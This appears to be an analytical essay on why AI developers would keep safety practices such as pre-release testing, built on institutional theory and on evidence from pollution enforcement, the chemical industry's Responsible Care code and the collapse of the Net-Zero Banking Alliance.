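# Why firms comply with AI safety rules: law, peers and professional norms, and how long the practices last

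## Three reasons organisations follow rules, and what each predicts when pressure changes

Institutional theory is a branch of sociology that studies why organisations adopt their rules, departments and routines, especially when efficiency alone would not have led them to do so. Sociologists developed most of it by studying schools, hospitals, city governments and large companies. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models, have adopted a set of safety practices, including some that the law now requires and others that began as promises. The theory is relevant to these practices because there has been little time to see how well they last.

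One such practice is testing a model before release. Before a developer sells access to a new model, its staff spend several weeks checking whether the model would help a user break into a computer network or grow a dangerous pathogen. The company might do this because a statute requires it and a regulator can fine the company or shut it out of the market. It might do it because every comparable company does, and its managers, unsure how much testing is enough, copy the market leader. Or the people who run the tests may think that releasing an untested model is bad work, as a structural engineer thinks about an unchecked drawing, and would object if told to skip it. These are the legal, peer and professional drivers.

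An outsider reading the published test results cannot tell which driver produced them, and most companies probably have some of each. The drivers become distinguishable when circumstances change, for example when the legislature repeals the statute, the market leader stops testing, or the testing team resigns. A practice is durable if it continues, in substance, after the pressure that produced it weakens or reverses. How durable testing is should depend on which driver produced it.

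### Why organisations in one field grow alike

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) introduced the threefold division in *The Iron Cage Revisited* to explain why organisations are so similar. Max Weber had attributed the similarity to efficiency, with competition forcing organisations into the same bureaucratic form, his "iron cage". DiMaggio and Powell argued that the pressure had since come from the state and the professions instead of the market. They studied organisational fields, each made up of firms that make similar things, together with their suppliers, customers and regulators. Within a field, in their view, managers acting rationally to change their organisations paradoxically make them more alike. The two sociologists called this growing similarity isomorphism and traced it to three pressures.

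Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, review what four decades of research made of the idea. Coercive pressure comes from power, typically the state's, and carries a threat of sanctions. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty: managers who do not know the right course copy organisations that look successful or influential. Normative pressure comes from a shared sense of the proper thing to do, and professions carry it, since people with the same training bring the same values into whichever organisation hires them. The review cites evidence for each. Employment-equity laws made American organisations change their structures and later their practices, although the organisations had a good deal of say in what compliance meant. A leading bank, when it went looking for practices to copy, chose prestigious firms and firms from which it had hired executives.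 (That second habit blurs the line between copying a rival and importing its professionals.)

The larger claim, that fields converge, has weaker support. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that most researchers had assumed convergence rather than tested it, and that the few who tested it measured different things. One study of British public bodies found that they largely complied with the pressures on them but converged much less on a common practice. Another found that American college programmes grew less alike as their field matured. The three pressures are therefore more useful as a list of causes to look for than as grounds for predicting that firms will become alike.

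W. Richard Scott, another sociologist, later sorted institutions by what holds them up. Scott and Davis, in *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes?*, set out his three "pillars". The regulative pillar consists of rules and sanctions, the normative pillar of internalised obligations, and the cultural-cognitive pillar of shared assumptions about how things are. Scott lined the pillars up with the three pressures roughly like this:

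| Driver | Pressure | Pillar | Why people comply | What makes the practice legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Coercive | Regulative | To gain rewards or avoid sanctions | It conforms to the law |
| Professional | Normative | Normative | They feel an obligation | It fits shared norms of proper conduct |
| Peer | Mimetic | Cultural-cognitive | They take it for granted | People recognise it as the natural way to do things |

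The match is loose in two places. Coercive pressure is wider than law, because it also covers demands from anyone on whom the organisation depends. Mimetic pressure is a process, whereas the cultural-cognitive pillar is a condition. A manager who copied a rival's testing policy remembers doing it and could undo it, unlike one who has never imagined releasing a product untested. Scott and Davis call cultural-cognitive elements "the most intransigent" of the three and regulative ones more superficial, because regulative elements are easier to design and alter. The table pairs the cultural-cognitive pillar with the peer driver, but copied practices can be the most durable only once people have stopped noticing the copying, and practices that began in 2023 are too recent for that.

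Customers, insurers and investors fall into the first of these gaps. They cannot fine a developer, so they are not part of the legal driver, but each can withhold something the developer needs. Boxenbaum and Jonsson give the example of a buyer that will only take on certified suppliers. Similarly, a bank could refuse to buy a model without test results, an insurer could decline to cover it, and an investor could make funding conditional on a safety review. This pressure should last exactly as long as the developer depends on whoever is applying it. A developer with plenty of customers can ignore a demanding one. If it is short of cash, though, it has to listen to its investors, who may well want the model released sooner.

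### The arithmetic of deterrence

For the legal driver economists have a compact rule. Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated the offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment to expect. For a firm that cares about nothing else, the rule comes to this:

comply if C < p × F

Here C is the cost of complying, p the probability that the regulator detects and punishes a violation, and F the penalty. The economic historian Douglass North, whom Scott and Davis quote, also considered the cost of finding violations and the severity of punishment essential to how institutions function.

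Suppose testing a model costs a developer $4 million, the fine for skipping it is $50 million, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected penalty is $5 million, so the developer tests. If the regulator then loses half its inspectors and the chance falls to 5%, the expected penalty drops to $2.5 million, and a purely calculating developer stops. The developer breaks even when the chance of getting caught is 8%, which is $4 million divided by $50 million. To make testing worthwhile again without hiring inspectors, the legislature would have to raise the fine above $80 million.

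Across an industry the effect is less abrupt. Suppose five developers have testing costs of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $6 million. At 10% detection four of them comply, and at 5% only two do. Those two continue because testing costs them less, and they need not be more principled than the others. Anyone claiming that a practice outlived its enforcement therefore has to check what it cost to continue. Compliance also depends on what managers believe p to be, and they may take a year or two to notice that the inspectors have gone.

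### Adopting a rule without following it

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, described organisations that comply on paper but not in practice, a case the deterrence rule leaves out because it treats compliance as a yes or a no. They separated formal structure, meaning the offices, policies and programmes on the organisation chart, from day-to-day work. They argued that much formal structure exists because society expects a proper organisation to have it. An organisation that installs the expected parts gains legitimacy, meaning that regulators, customers, staff and the public see it as acting properly. Legitimacy brings resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the parts do anything.

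The parts an organisation is expected to have often get in the way of its work, and different groups' expectations conflict. Meyer and Rowan considered four responses and found a drawback in each. An organisation can refuse the expectations and lose the support that came with them. It can conform rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, who soon see that things do not function. It can admit openly that its structure does not fit its work, which destroys the legitimacy it sought. Or it can promise reform, which concedes that the present arrangement is no good. Organisations instead decouple, keeping the formal structure but letting the work proceed independently of it. Managers delegate the awkward activities to professionals and do not look closely. Goals become vague, data on results go missing, and inspection becomes ceremonial. A decoupled developer would have a testing policy, a safety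 committee and a published report for every model, but no test result could change a launch date.

Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outsiders find the output hard to judge. A high school graduate, for example, is much harder to discredit than a car, which buyers and governments can inspect and a court can condemn. Model safety is more like schooling than car manufacturing in this respect, because catastrophes that did not happen cannot be counted. Charley Johnson, who writes a newsletter on technology and society, draws the parallel for corporate AI ethics in *The Responsible AI Cage*. He argues that principles documents and advisory boards mostly signal membership of a group that takes AI seriously, and that changes in how the organisation makes decisions come second. He offers this as an anecdotal impression, so it is weak evidence.

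Decoupling need not involve bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who keep up the display often also commit to making things work behind the scenes. But decoupling depends on outsiders' trust, so Boxenbaum and Jonsson infer that a decoupled organisation will try to avoid scrutiny, or at least control it. Resistance to scrutiny is therefore a practical sign to look for. A company whose daily work matches its policy has less to fear from an external evaluator, an outside body that tests its models or audits its safety controls, than a company whose work doesn't, though both may have trade secrets to protect.

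People take a truly institutionalised practice for granted and act on it, so it is hard to see how organisations could also decouple it from action. Tolbert and Zucker (1994) raise this problem in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations: Legitimate but not Institutionalized*, and doubt that decoupled structures should be called institutions at all. Many corporate policies are likewise legitimate but not institutionalised, so a document that is still on a company's website is poor evidence that the practice it describes will last.

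Decoupling is only one way a firm can respond to pressure. In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes*, Christine Oliver (1991) objected that earlier theorists had assumed conformity, and laid out five responses running from passive to active. A developer facing a testing rule could acquiesce and run the tests, or compromise by negotiating for fewer tests. It could avoid the rule, by decoupling or by launching the product somewhere the rule does not apply. It could defy the rule openly and release the model untested. Or it could manipulate the source of the pressure, for instance by getting its own people onto the committee that writes the testing standard. Oliver expected more resistance where a rule would bring the firm little legitimacy or economic gain, clashes with its goals, or comes from someone the firm hardly depends on. Most of these moves leave the published policy intact,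 so they are easy to miss.

### How practices spread, and how they end

The best-known evidence that reasons for adoption change over time comes from American cities' adoption of civil service reform, which replaced political patronage with hiring and promotion on merit. In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) followed the reform's spread between 1880 and 1935. Cities adopted it quickly where their state required it and slowly elsewhere. Among cities without a state requirement, traits such as size and immigrant population predicted adoption until about 1915, which suggests that early adopters wanted to fix particular problems in their administrations. After that, these traits no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that cities were by then adopting the reform because it had come to be expected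 of a proper city.

The conclusion rests partly on the fading of a correlation, which could have other explanations. Late adopters may have seen the reform work elsewhere and sensibly copied it; Tolbert and Zucker themselves argued in 1994 that watching others is an efficient way to judge a new structure. The study also measured when cities adopted the rules, not how faithfully officials applied them or whether they would have dropped them if fashion had changed. Still, its comparison of early and late adopters applies to other fields. Early adopters should keep a practice for as long as they have the problem that led them to adopt it, while late adopters who followed convention should be more willing to drop it once convention changes.

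A year after her paper on responses, Oliver asked in *The Antecedents of Deinstitutionalization* (1992) why organisations abandon practices that everyone had accepted. She grouped the causes as political, functional and social. Political causes include poor performance and the arrival of people whose interests the practice does not serve. Functional causes arise when the practice is no longer worthwhile, or when competition for resources makes it seem dispensable. Social causes, such as staff turnover, mergers and new laws, break up the group that shared the old assumptions. She added that any practice tends to erode slowly, and that inertia counteracts all these pressures.

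A company can therefore stop safety testing without anyone deciding to end it, because enough of the people who knew the reasons for it have left. Competition also puts direct pressure on testing, since three weeks of tests seem like a longer delay when a rival releases every two months than when it released once a year.

### The economists' objection

These reasons may all be forms of cost-benefit calculation. A firm might seek legitimacy because it brings in customers, copy a rival because copying is cheaper than research, and let its engineers have their tests because replacing engineers costs money. Tolbert and Zucker, themselves institutional theorists, partly accept this view, writing that "social does not imply non-rational". They argue that an older approach, resource dependence, already explains why organisations in similar surroundings look alike, because each one accommodates whoever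 controls what it needs. That would leave institutional theory with little to add.

The standard reply comes from Robert Kagan and John Scholz's *The Criminology of the Corporation and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984), which describes three kinds of company that break rules. The amoral calculator breaks them when it pays. The political citizen generally obeys, but breaks rules that its managers think unreasonable or illegitimate. The incompetent organisation means to comply but fails because nobody trained the staff or read the regulation. Calculators call for an inspector who acts as a police officer, political citizens for one who can explain and bargain like a politician, and incompetent organisations for one who acts as a consultant. Halving the chance of detection changes only the calculator's behaviour. The political citizen might even comply better with fewer inspectors, if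 those who left were the officious ones.

Later researchers found that the same firm often has several of these motives. Søren Winter and Peter May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, surveyed Danish farmers and found that fear of penalties, a sense of duty, concern for other people's opinion and knowledge of the rules all contributed to compliance. Surveys of this sort can overstate the role of duty, because people like to report it.

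The strength of the objection depends on what counts as a benefit. If an engineer's peace of mind counts, then every act is a calculation and the theory can never be wrong, so it predicts nothing. If only money counts, the theory makes a testable prediction that no company keeps up a costly practice unless it expects the practice to bring in revenue or reduce penalties. Even someone fully persuaded by the objection would want to know which cost or benefit had changed, because a smaller inspectorate, a rival's change of policy and a wave of resignations affect a company in different ways.

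### Predictions, and what would count against them

Because firms comply for a mix of reasons, a fair test of these explanations requires a case where one pressure changes while the others stay roughly constant. Such cases are rare because governments tend to relax enforcement just as opinion in the industry turns against the rules, and several explanations then fit equally well.

If a firm keeps up a practice only because of the law, it should cut back soon after managers realise that the expected penalty, given the chance of being caught, has fallen below the cost of the practice. It should first cut what inspectors cannot see, so the testing behind a report should shrink before the report disappears. It would be evidence against this explanation if a firm kept paying a substantial recurring cost for years after enforcement lapsed, without expecting enforcement to return and without customers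 asking for the practice. Continued use of equipment that was bought long ago and is cheap to run would not count, because deterrence also predicts that the firm would keep using it.

A practice that firms follow because their peers do should survive the repeal of a law, as long as the firms that others watch keep it up. If a prominent firm drops it, others should follow within months and in a cluster, because each departure makes the next one easier. This prediction fails if a leader drops the practice and nobody follows, or if a firm with no other reason to continue carries on alone. After a few decades, though, a copied practice may become taken for granted, the kind Scott and Davis call intransigent, and a firm that dropped it would then merely look odd. This exception could be used to excuse any failed prediction, so one has to decide beforehand which kind a practice is. If managers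 still debate its merits at meetings, it is not yet taken for granted.

A practice that staff follow out of professional conviction should survive changes in the law and in what rivals do. Scott (1987), in *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory*, traces the reasoning to Philip Selznick, an earlier sociologist for whom institutionalising a practice meant valuing it for its own sake, beyond its usefulness. But because the practice depends on the people who hold that conviction, it should weaken when the trained staff leave or when managers take away their power to delay a release, even if the law and the competition have not changed. It would be strong evidence against the professional driver if the same staff, with the same authority, dropped the practice soon after outside pressure eased. Less obviously, it would also be evidence against it if a company replaced the whole team and the testing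 continued exactly as before, because something other than the team's convictions must have been sustaining it.

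## Pollution law in the United States: what plants do when nobody is checking

Researchers have measured the effect of law on compliance more thoroughly than the effects of peers or professional norms, and their best measurements come from pollution control. Large American plants must report every month what they discharge into rivers, and regulators record each inspection and fine. Since the early 2000s a satellite has also recorded particles in the air on days when ground monitors are off. Economists can therefore compare how firms behave when punishment looks likely and when it does not.

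### What one fine does to other mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, used records from 1988 to 1996 to study 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills under 23 state and federal authorities. They checked whether each pipe's monthly discharge of two common wastewater pollutants, suspended solids and oxygen-depleting organic waste, exceeded the permit limit. They then estimated how the probability of a violation changed after the regulator fined any mill in the state.

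In the year after a fine, that probability fell by about 64% across the state. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the figure only to 67%. Managers at other mills apparently took the fine as news about the regulator and raised their estimate of the risk. Formal warnings and orders that cost no money had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection had much less effect than an additional fine.

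Regulators imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000 over a period with 423 violations, or about $2,700 per violation. Such a small sum can hardly explain on its own why large paper mills complied. Shimshack and Ward point out that a fine may also bring bad publicity and damage a mill's relationship with its regulator.

Twenty-four fines, from only eight of the 23 authorities, are weak evidence for so large an estimate. Regulators might also have fined mills after unusually bad spells that would have ended anyway, but this probably explains little of the estimate, because bad spells faded within about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. The bigger worry is that the mills reported their own discharges. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that reported compliance changed when an inspector was present, but inspectors had to discuss each visit with management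 beforehand, so a mill could have polluted less while they were there.

### Days when the monitor is off

Air monitoring can avoid this problem. American counties must keep the fine particles in their air below national limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits and it can lose federal highway money, so both plant managers and local officials have reason to avoid failing. Monitors are expensive to run, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, lets many sites run theirs only one day in six. It publishes the year's dates in advance.

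*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites in 563 counties that monitored one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, roughly the difference between a weekday and a weekend. The gap was over 7% when a county's readings had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, and close to zero when its air had recently been clean. There was no gap at sites that monitored every day, or at sites that measured pollutants for which no standard existed. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the monitoring schedule.

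For this report, the study's main weakness is that it cannot identify who was responsible. The satellite passes once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measures the whole column of air above a square ten kilometres wide, so it can't distinguish factory smoke from car exhaust. Local governments seem to have contributed, since they were about 10% more likely to issue an air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less, on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one.

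Some local officials may have gone further and shut down monitors during pollution alerts. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns that coincided with local alerts, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Legal pressure affected these governments too, but it pushed them to get good monitor readings, which don't always mean the air is clean.

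### The relaxation of March 2020

In March 2020, the EPA announced that it would not seek penalties for certain failures to monitor, test and report pollution. The policy was to expire on August 31, according to Brookings' *Amid COVID-19, don't ignore the links between poor air quality*. In *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Persico and Johnson (2021) compared counties that had many sites on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of plants that handle hazardous chemicals, with counties that had few. They used difference in differences, a method that compares the changes in the two groups and attributes the gap to the policy. Pollution rose by 11.8% in the counties with many sites relative to those with few.

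The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, which is a strong assumption for the spring of 2020. Lockdowns emptied roads and offices but left many factories running, so the air in industrial counties might have worsened relative to air elsewhere even without any change at the EPA. The estimate also changed between drafts, and Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* reported 14% for an earlier version. Because the policy dealt mainly with monitoring and paperwork, plants that polluted more were presumably relying on missing data to hide it, but nobody has shown this directly. The study suggests that relaxing enforcement made the air worse, but its estimate of 11.8% deserves little confidence.

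### Mills that do more than the law asks

Interviews with managers give a different impression of the same industry. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003) studied 14 pulp mills in Washington, Georgia, British Columbia, Australia and New Zealand. They interviewed managers, regulators and environmental activists, and collected discharge data for 1998 and 1999. The nine American and Canadian mills whose permits they could compare discharged on average 38% of the organic waste and 36% of the solids that the law allowed.

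American regulators fined mills more readily than the others did, but American mills were not the cleanest, and mills within one state or province differed as much as mills in different countries. Fear of punishment therefore does not explain the remaining differences between mills. Kagan and colleagues attributed them to each mill's "social license", meaning what neighbours and activists would tolerate, and to the attitude of its management, which they graded from "environmental laggards" to "true believers". Social license is still coercive pressure, but it does not come from the law. Money also mattered, since mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s tended to be cleaner at the end of the decade.

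The sample was only fourteen mills, and it was not random. All of them had agreed to cooperate, and the researchers picked three for their excellent reputations. Mills may also discharge less than the limit partly out of caution about the law, because discharges vary from month to month and a manager who never wants to exceed the limit has to aim well below it. Regulators had also forced much of the earlier clean-up. American rules made mills install a second stage of wastewater treatment in the 1970s, while coastal mills in British Columbia faced no such requirement until the 1990s.

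In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) then examined whether firms notice when others are punished. They picked eight severe penalties that the EPA had announced in 2000 and telephoned environmental managers at 233 firms in the same industries. While 42% recognised the case from their own industry, 89% could recall some fine against another firm, and 63% had at some point acted in response to such news. Usually they had reviewed their existing programmes, though 32% had changed equipment.

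Thornton and colleagues found little sign that managers act on news of a penalty elsewhere because it makes them think punishment more likely, as deterrence theory predicts. Managers who rated the risk of detection and a fine higher were no more likely to have acted than the rest. The researchers suggest that firms take such news as a reminder to check that staff are following the firm's own routines, and as reassurance that competitors who cheat get caught. The survey relies on what managers remembered and chose to report, with no discharge records to check their answers against.

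### Why both can be right

The violations that the economists measured were rare. In Shimshack and Ward's sample, the average mill discharged about 35% of what its permit allowed, much the same as the mills that Kagan and his colleagues visited, and only about 1.2% of monthly readings broke the limit. A 64% fall after a fine takes that rate below half a percent. This is a large improvement among the few mills that were about to break the rules, but the great majority carried on as before, complying in most months for reasons that may have little to do with the latest fine.

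Even so, pulp mill managers in one study responded to single fines, while most managers surveyed in the other had not heard of a severe penalty in their own industry. The difference may be due to the kind of firm. A state has only a few large pulp mills, all dealing with the same regulator, whereas about 70% of the facilities in the survey had fewer than 100 employees. Managers may also not know what influences them. When Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, surveyed local companies, 38% said they had made changes after hearing about inspections and only 14% after hearing about penalties on other firms. In the mills' records, however, fines had a much larger effect than inspections. Discharge data are better evidence than recollections of whether fines work, but they don't show why the other mills were so far below their limits.

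Enforcement may matter even to managers who could not name a recent case. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers in chemicals and electroplating and found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any particular penalty. These managers took it for granted that environmental law would be enforced. Thornton and colleagues quote an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the 5% got caught. If firms are anything like that, only a few would be tempted to break the rules when enforcement first ended, and most of the others would follow once they saw those few go unpunished.

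### Whether penalties can weaken other motives

In Bowles's account, punishment supports people's willingness to comply. But it might also undermine that willingness by turning an obligation into something people can pay to escape, an effect economists and psychologists call crowding out. In the standard example, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. Some parents regularly collected their children late, which left a teacher waiting. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four made no change.

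Over the next few weeks, late pick-ups roughly doubled at the six centres, with no such rise at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept arriving late about as often as they had under it.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have begun to treat the extra time as a service with a price, and continued to do so after the fine ended. Or they may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them. The second explanation requires no loss of conscience, since parents who had feared, for example, losing their child's place now knew that the worst penalty was a few shekels. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and it covers only four weeks after the fine ended.

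The finding about parents applies only partly to firms. The parents knew the teachers they were inconveniencing and had faced no fine before the experiment. Paper mills have always faced some risk of punishment, and American environmental law can send managers to prison. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills broke their limits more often after being fined, as we would expect if fines had led them to treat pollution as something they could buy. The survey by Thornton and colleagues is also evidence against this. When they described the actual penalty in the severe case, 85% of managers considered it reasonable, and most of those who disagreed thought it too lenient.

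Crowding out looks more plausible for small, routine charges, such as a fixed fee for a late report, which a firm could easily treat as an ordinary cost. None of these studies isolates that kind of penalty.

### When enforcement fades

After a regulator stops issuing fines, its reputation can continue to deter violations for a year or two. Shimshack and Ward measured a 64% reduction in violations in the first year after a fine and a reduction of about 27% in the second, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Firms that know exactly when they are unobserved can respond within a day if their equipment allows it. The counties with the largest gaps in Zou's data tended to have many wood-product factories, which run at about 60% of capacity and can move work to another day. Coal-fired power stations often run around the clock and cannot easily do so.

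Zou also tracked pollution near monitoring sites that closed permanently. It rose on the days that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the other five. The overall increase was less than 1%, too little to distinguish from chance. Factories near those sites were still subject to permits and inspections, so the closures removed only one of the legal checks on them.

Small firms are likely to lapse first. Among the American paper mills, smaller ones broke their pollution limits more often. Gunningham and colleagues found that small and medium-sized companies worried about legal penalties much more than large ones did, while most chemical firms with a reputation to protect went well beyond what the law required. Few people outside the industry have heard of any given electroplating shop, so it has little reputation to lose. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan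 and Gunningham, 2009) reports the limits of social pressure in trucking.

Large, well-known firms would probably keep complying longer, but none of these studies tracked them through several years without enforcement. The managers who told interviewers they cared about their neighbours' opinion all worked under a regulator who could still fine them.

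## Chemical makers and banks: two industry pacts that relied on peers

Some industries have tried to raise standards without a regulator's power to fine, by having companies make the same promises and monitor one another. American chemical makers adopted a pact called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster, and it still exists. Large banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 and closed it four years later.

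### A code written after a disaster

In December 1984 toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so each had reason to worry about accidents at the others. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one firm did more harm to other chemical firms after Bhopal than before it.

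The chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it the following year. Companies had to take part to belong to the association. Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices for matters such as emergency planning, worker safety and pollution prevention. The codes did not set targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company might have complied by using less office paper. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

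Nobody outside the industry checked whether members kept these promises. Each company graded itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. Its board was made up of executives from the companies it would have had to punish. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited the penalties members could impose on one another. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Instead of penalties, the association relied on chief executives' embarrassment in front of their peers at closed meetings, and on workshops where companies could copy one another's methods.

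The codes required members to make their safety and environmental policies public, but outsiders who asked about them got few full answers. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 participating plants with nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information. One would expect such reluctance from decoupled companies, although some plants may have had nobody trained to take the call.

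### Whether members polluted less

The Toxics Release Inventory gave King and Lenox better evidence than telephone calls. They used it to follow about 1,500 chemical companies with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

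Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to belong to the association in 1990. That alone doesn't count against the programme, since dirty companies had the most to learn from it, but they did not catch up. Before 1990, members had been cutting their emissions at about the same pace as other companies. From 1990 on, annual cuts grew by an average of about 11 percentage points at the other companies and only about 2 at members.

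Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could truthfully have reported progress and credited the programme. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

King and Lenox were more confident that membership hadn't helped than that it had done harm. Members improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but this result lost statistical significance when they compared each company with its own record before and after it joined or left. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so the test relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

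The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the programme began. If companies mainly wanted that protection, they could get it by joining, and spending more on pollution control would have added little.

### More pollution but fewer accidents

Companies choose whether to join a trade association, and whatever leads them to join may also affect how much they pollute. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a later study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they used influences on the company's other plants, which could push the company to join without affecting pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a factory in New Jersey might persuade the parent company to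 join, but would not directly affect its factory in Louisiana.

On this comparison, membership of the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. That equals about four years of progress, since the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. But the size of the effect is doubtful. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reported that air pollution per employee had fallen by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% elsewhere. The estimated increase therefore depends on how the model adjusts for differences between the two groups, such as their initial pollution levels. No version of the study found that membership reduced pollution on average.

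The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted 304 accidents in which at least one worker died or three went to hospital. In the raw figures, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. After adjusting for the kind of company that joined, they estimated that members' plants had 1.3 accidents per 100 with the programme and would have had about 4.3 without it, a reduction of 69%.

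That estimate is statistically significant only by the loosest conventional standard. Matching members' plants with similar plants elsewhere gave a much smaller reduction, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that reduction would be worthwhile, but the evidence that the programme prevented accidents is weaker than the 69% figure suggests.

Both findings could still be true, because preventing accidents and cutting pollution cost companies different amounts. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company can prevent many accidents fairly cheaply by getting senior managers to attend to safety and correct mistakes, and that it then saves on insurance and legal claims. Workers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and since the law did not limit many of the chemicals on the register, a company saved little by emitting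 less of them. Chief executives who had to sign a safety report and face their peers each quarter may well have needed only a reminder to take safety measures that already saved money. On this reading, peer pressure could make managers attend to safety without being strong enough to make them spend large sums for no return.

### What outside auditors changed

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme because following its codes no longer set them apart. The association then announced that members would have to hire independent auditors from 2005. Every member had to pass a first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate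 every three years.

In the published version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of the audits on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

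An effect too small to detect is still possible, but the design of the audits is a likely reason for these results. The association had added outside audits without first deciding what results members should achieve. Auditors checked that a company had a management system, with procedures for setting targets and reviewing progress, but did not hold it to any level of emissions. A company could therefore pass by having good procedures for pursuing an undemanding target.

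Accident rates may have had less room to fall. Li and colleagues (2014) found that between 1995 and 2010 members' plants were no longer safer than others. Either the programme had helped mainly in its first years, or the rest of the industry had caught up. Catching up seems plausible, because in 1992 the federal workplace safety agency introduced a rule on preventing chemical accidents that applied to members and non-members alike.

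### The banks' alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had more ambitious aims than the chemical makers' code but fewer means of achieving them. It started with 43 banks on 21 April 2021, according to *43 banks launch net zero banking alliance*, an announcement by UNEP FI, the United Nations body that convened it. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed through loans and investments to net zero by 2050, and to set interim targets for 2030. At its peak the alliance had more than 140 members in 44 countries, according to BankTrack, a campaign group that monitored it. Canary Media's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance's carbon commitment* notes that some of the alliance's guidelines were optional even for members.

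Donald Trump, who had promised more oil and gas production, won the American presidential election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in early December, and within about five weeks Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had left too. Canadian banks followed in January 2025, and the British banks HSBC and Barclays in the summer. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on climate action* reports that the remaining members had meanwhile voted to relax the requirement to align with the Paris climate agreement. In August the alliance paused its work and proposed to end membership and become a source of guidance. On 3 October it announced that members had approved the change and that it would close immediately, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025).

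Banks' net-zero commitments may not have changed their practices much to begin with. In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez (2024) used European credit records to compare banks with and without such commitments. After committing, banks did not reduce the supply of credit to the sectors they had targeted or finance more renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely than others to set climate targets or cut emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

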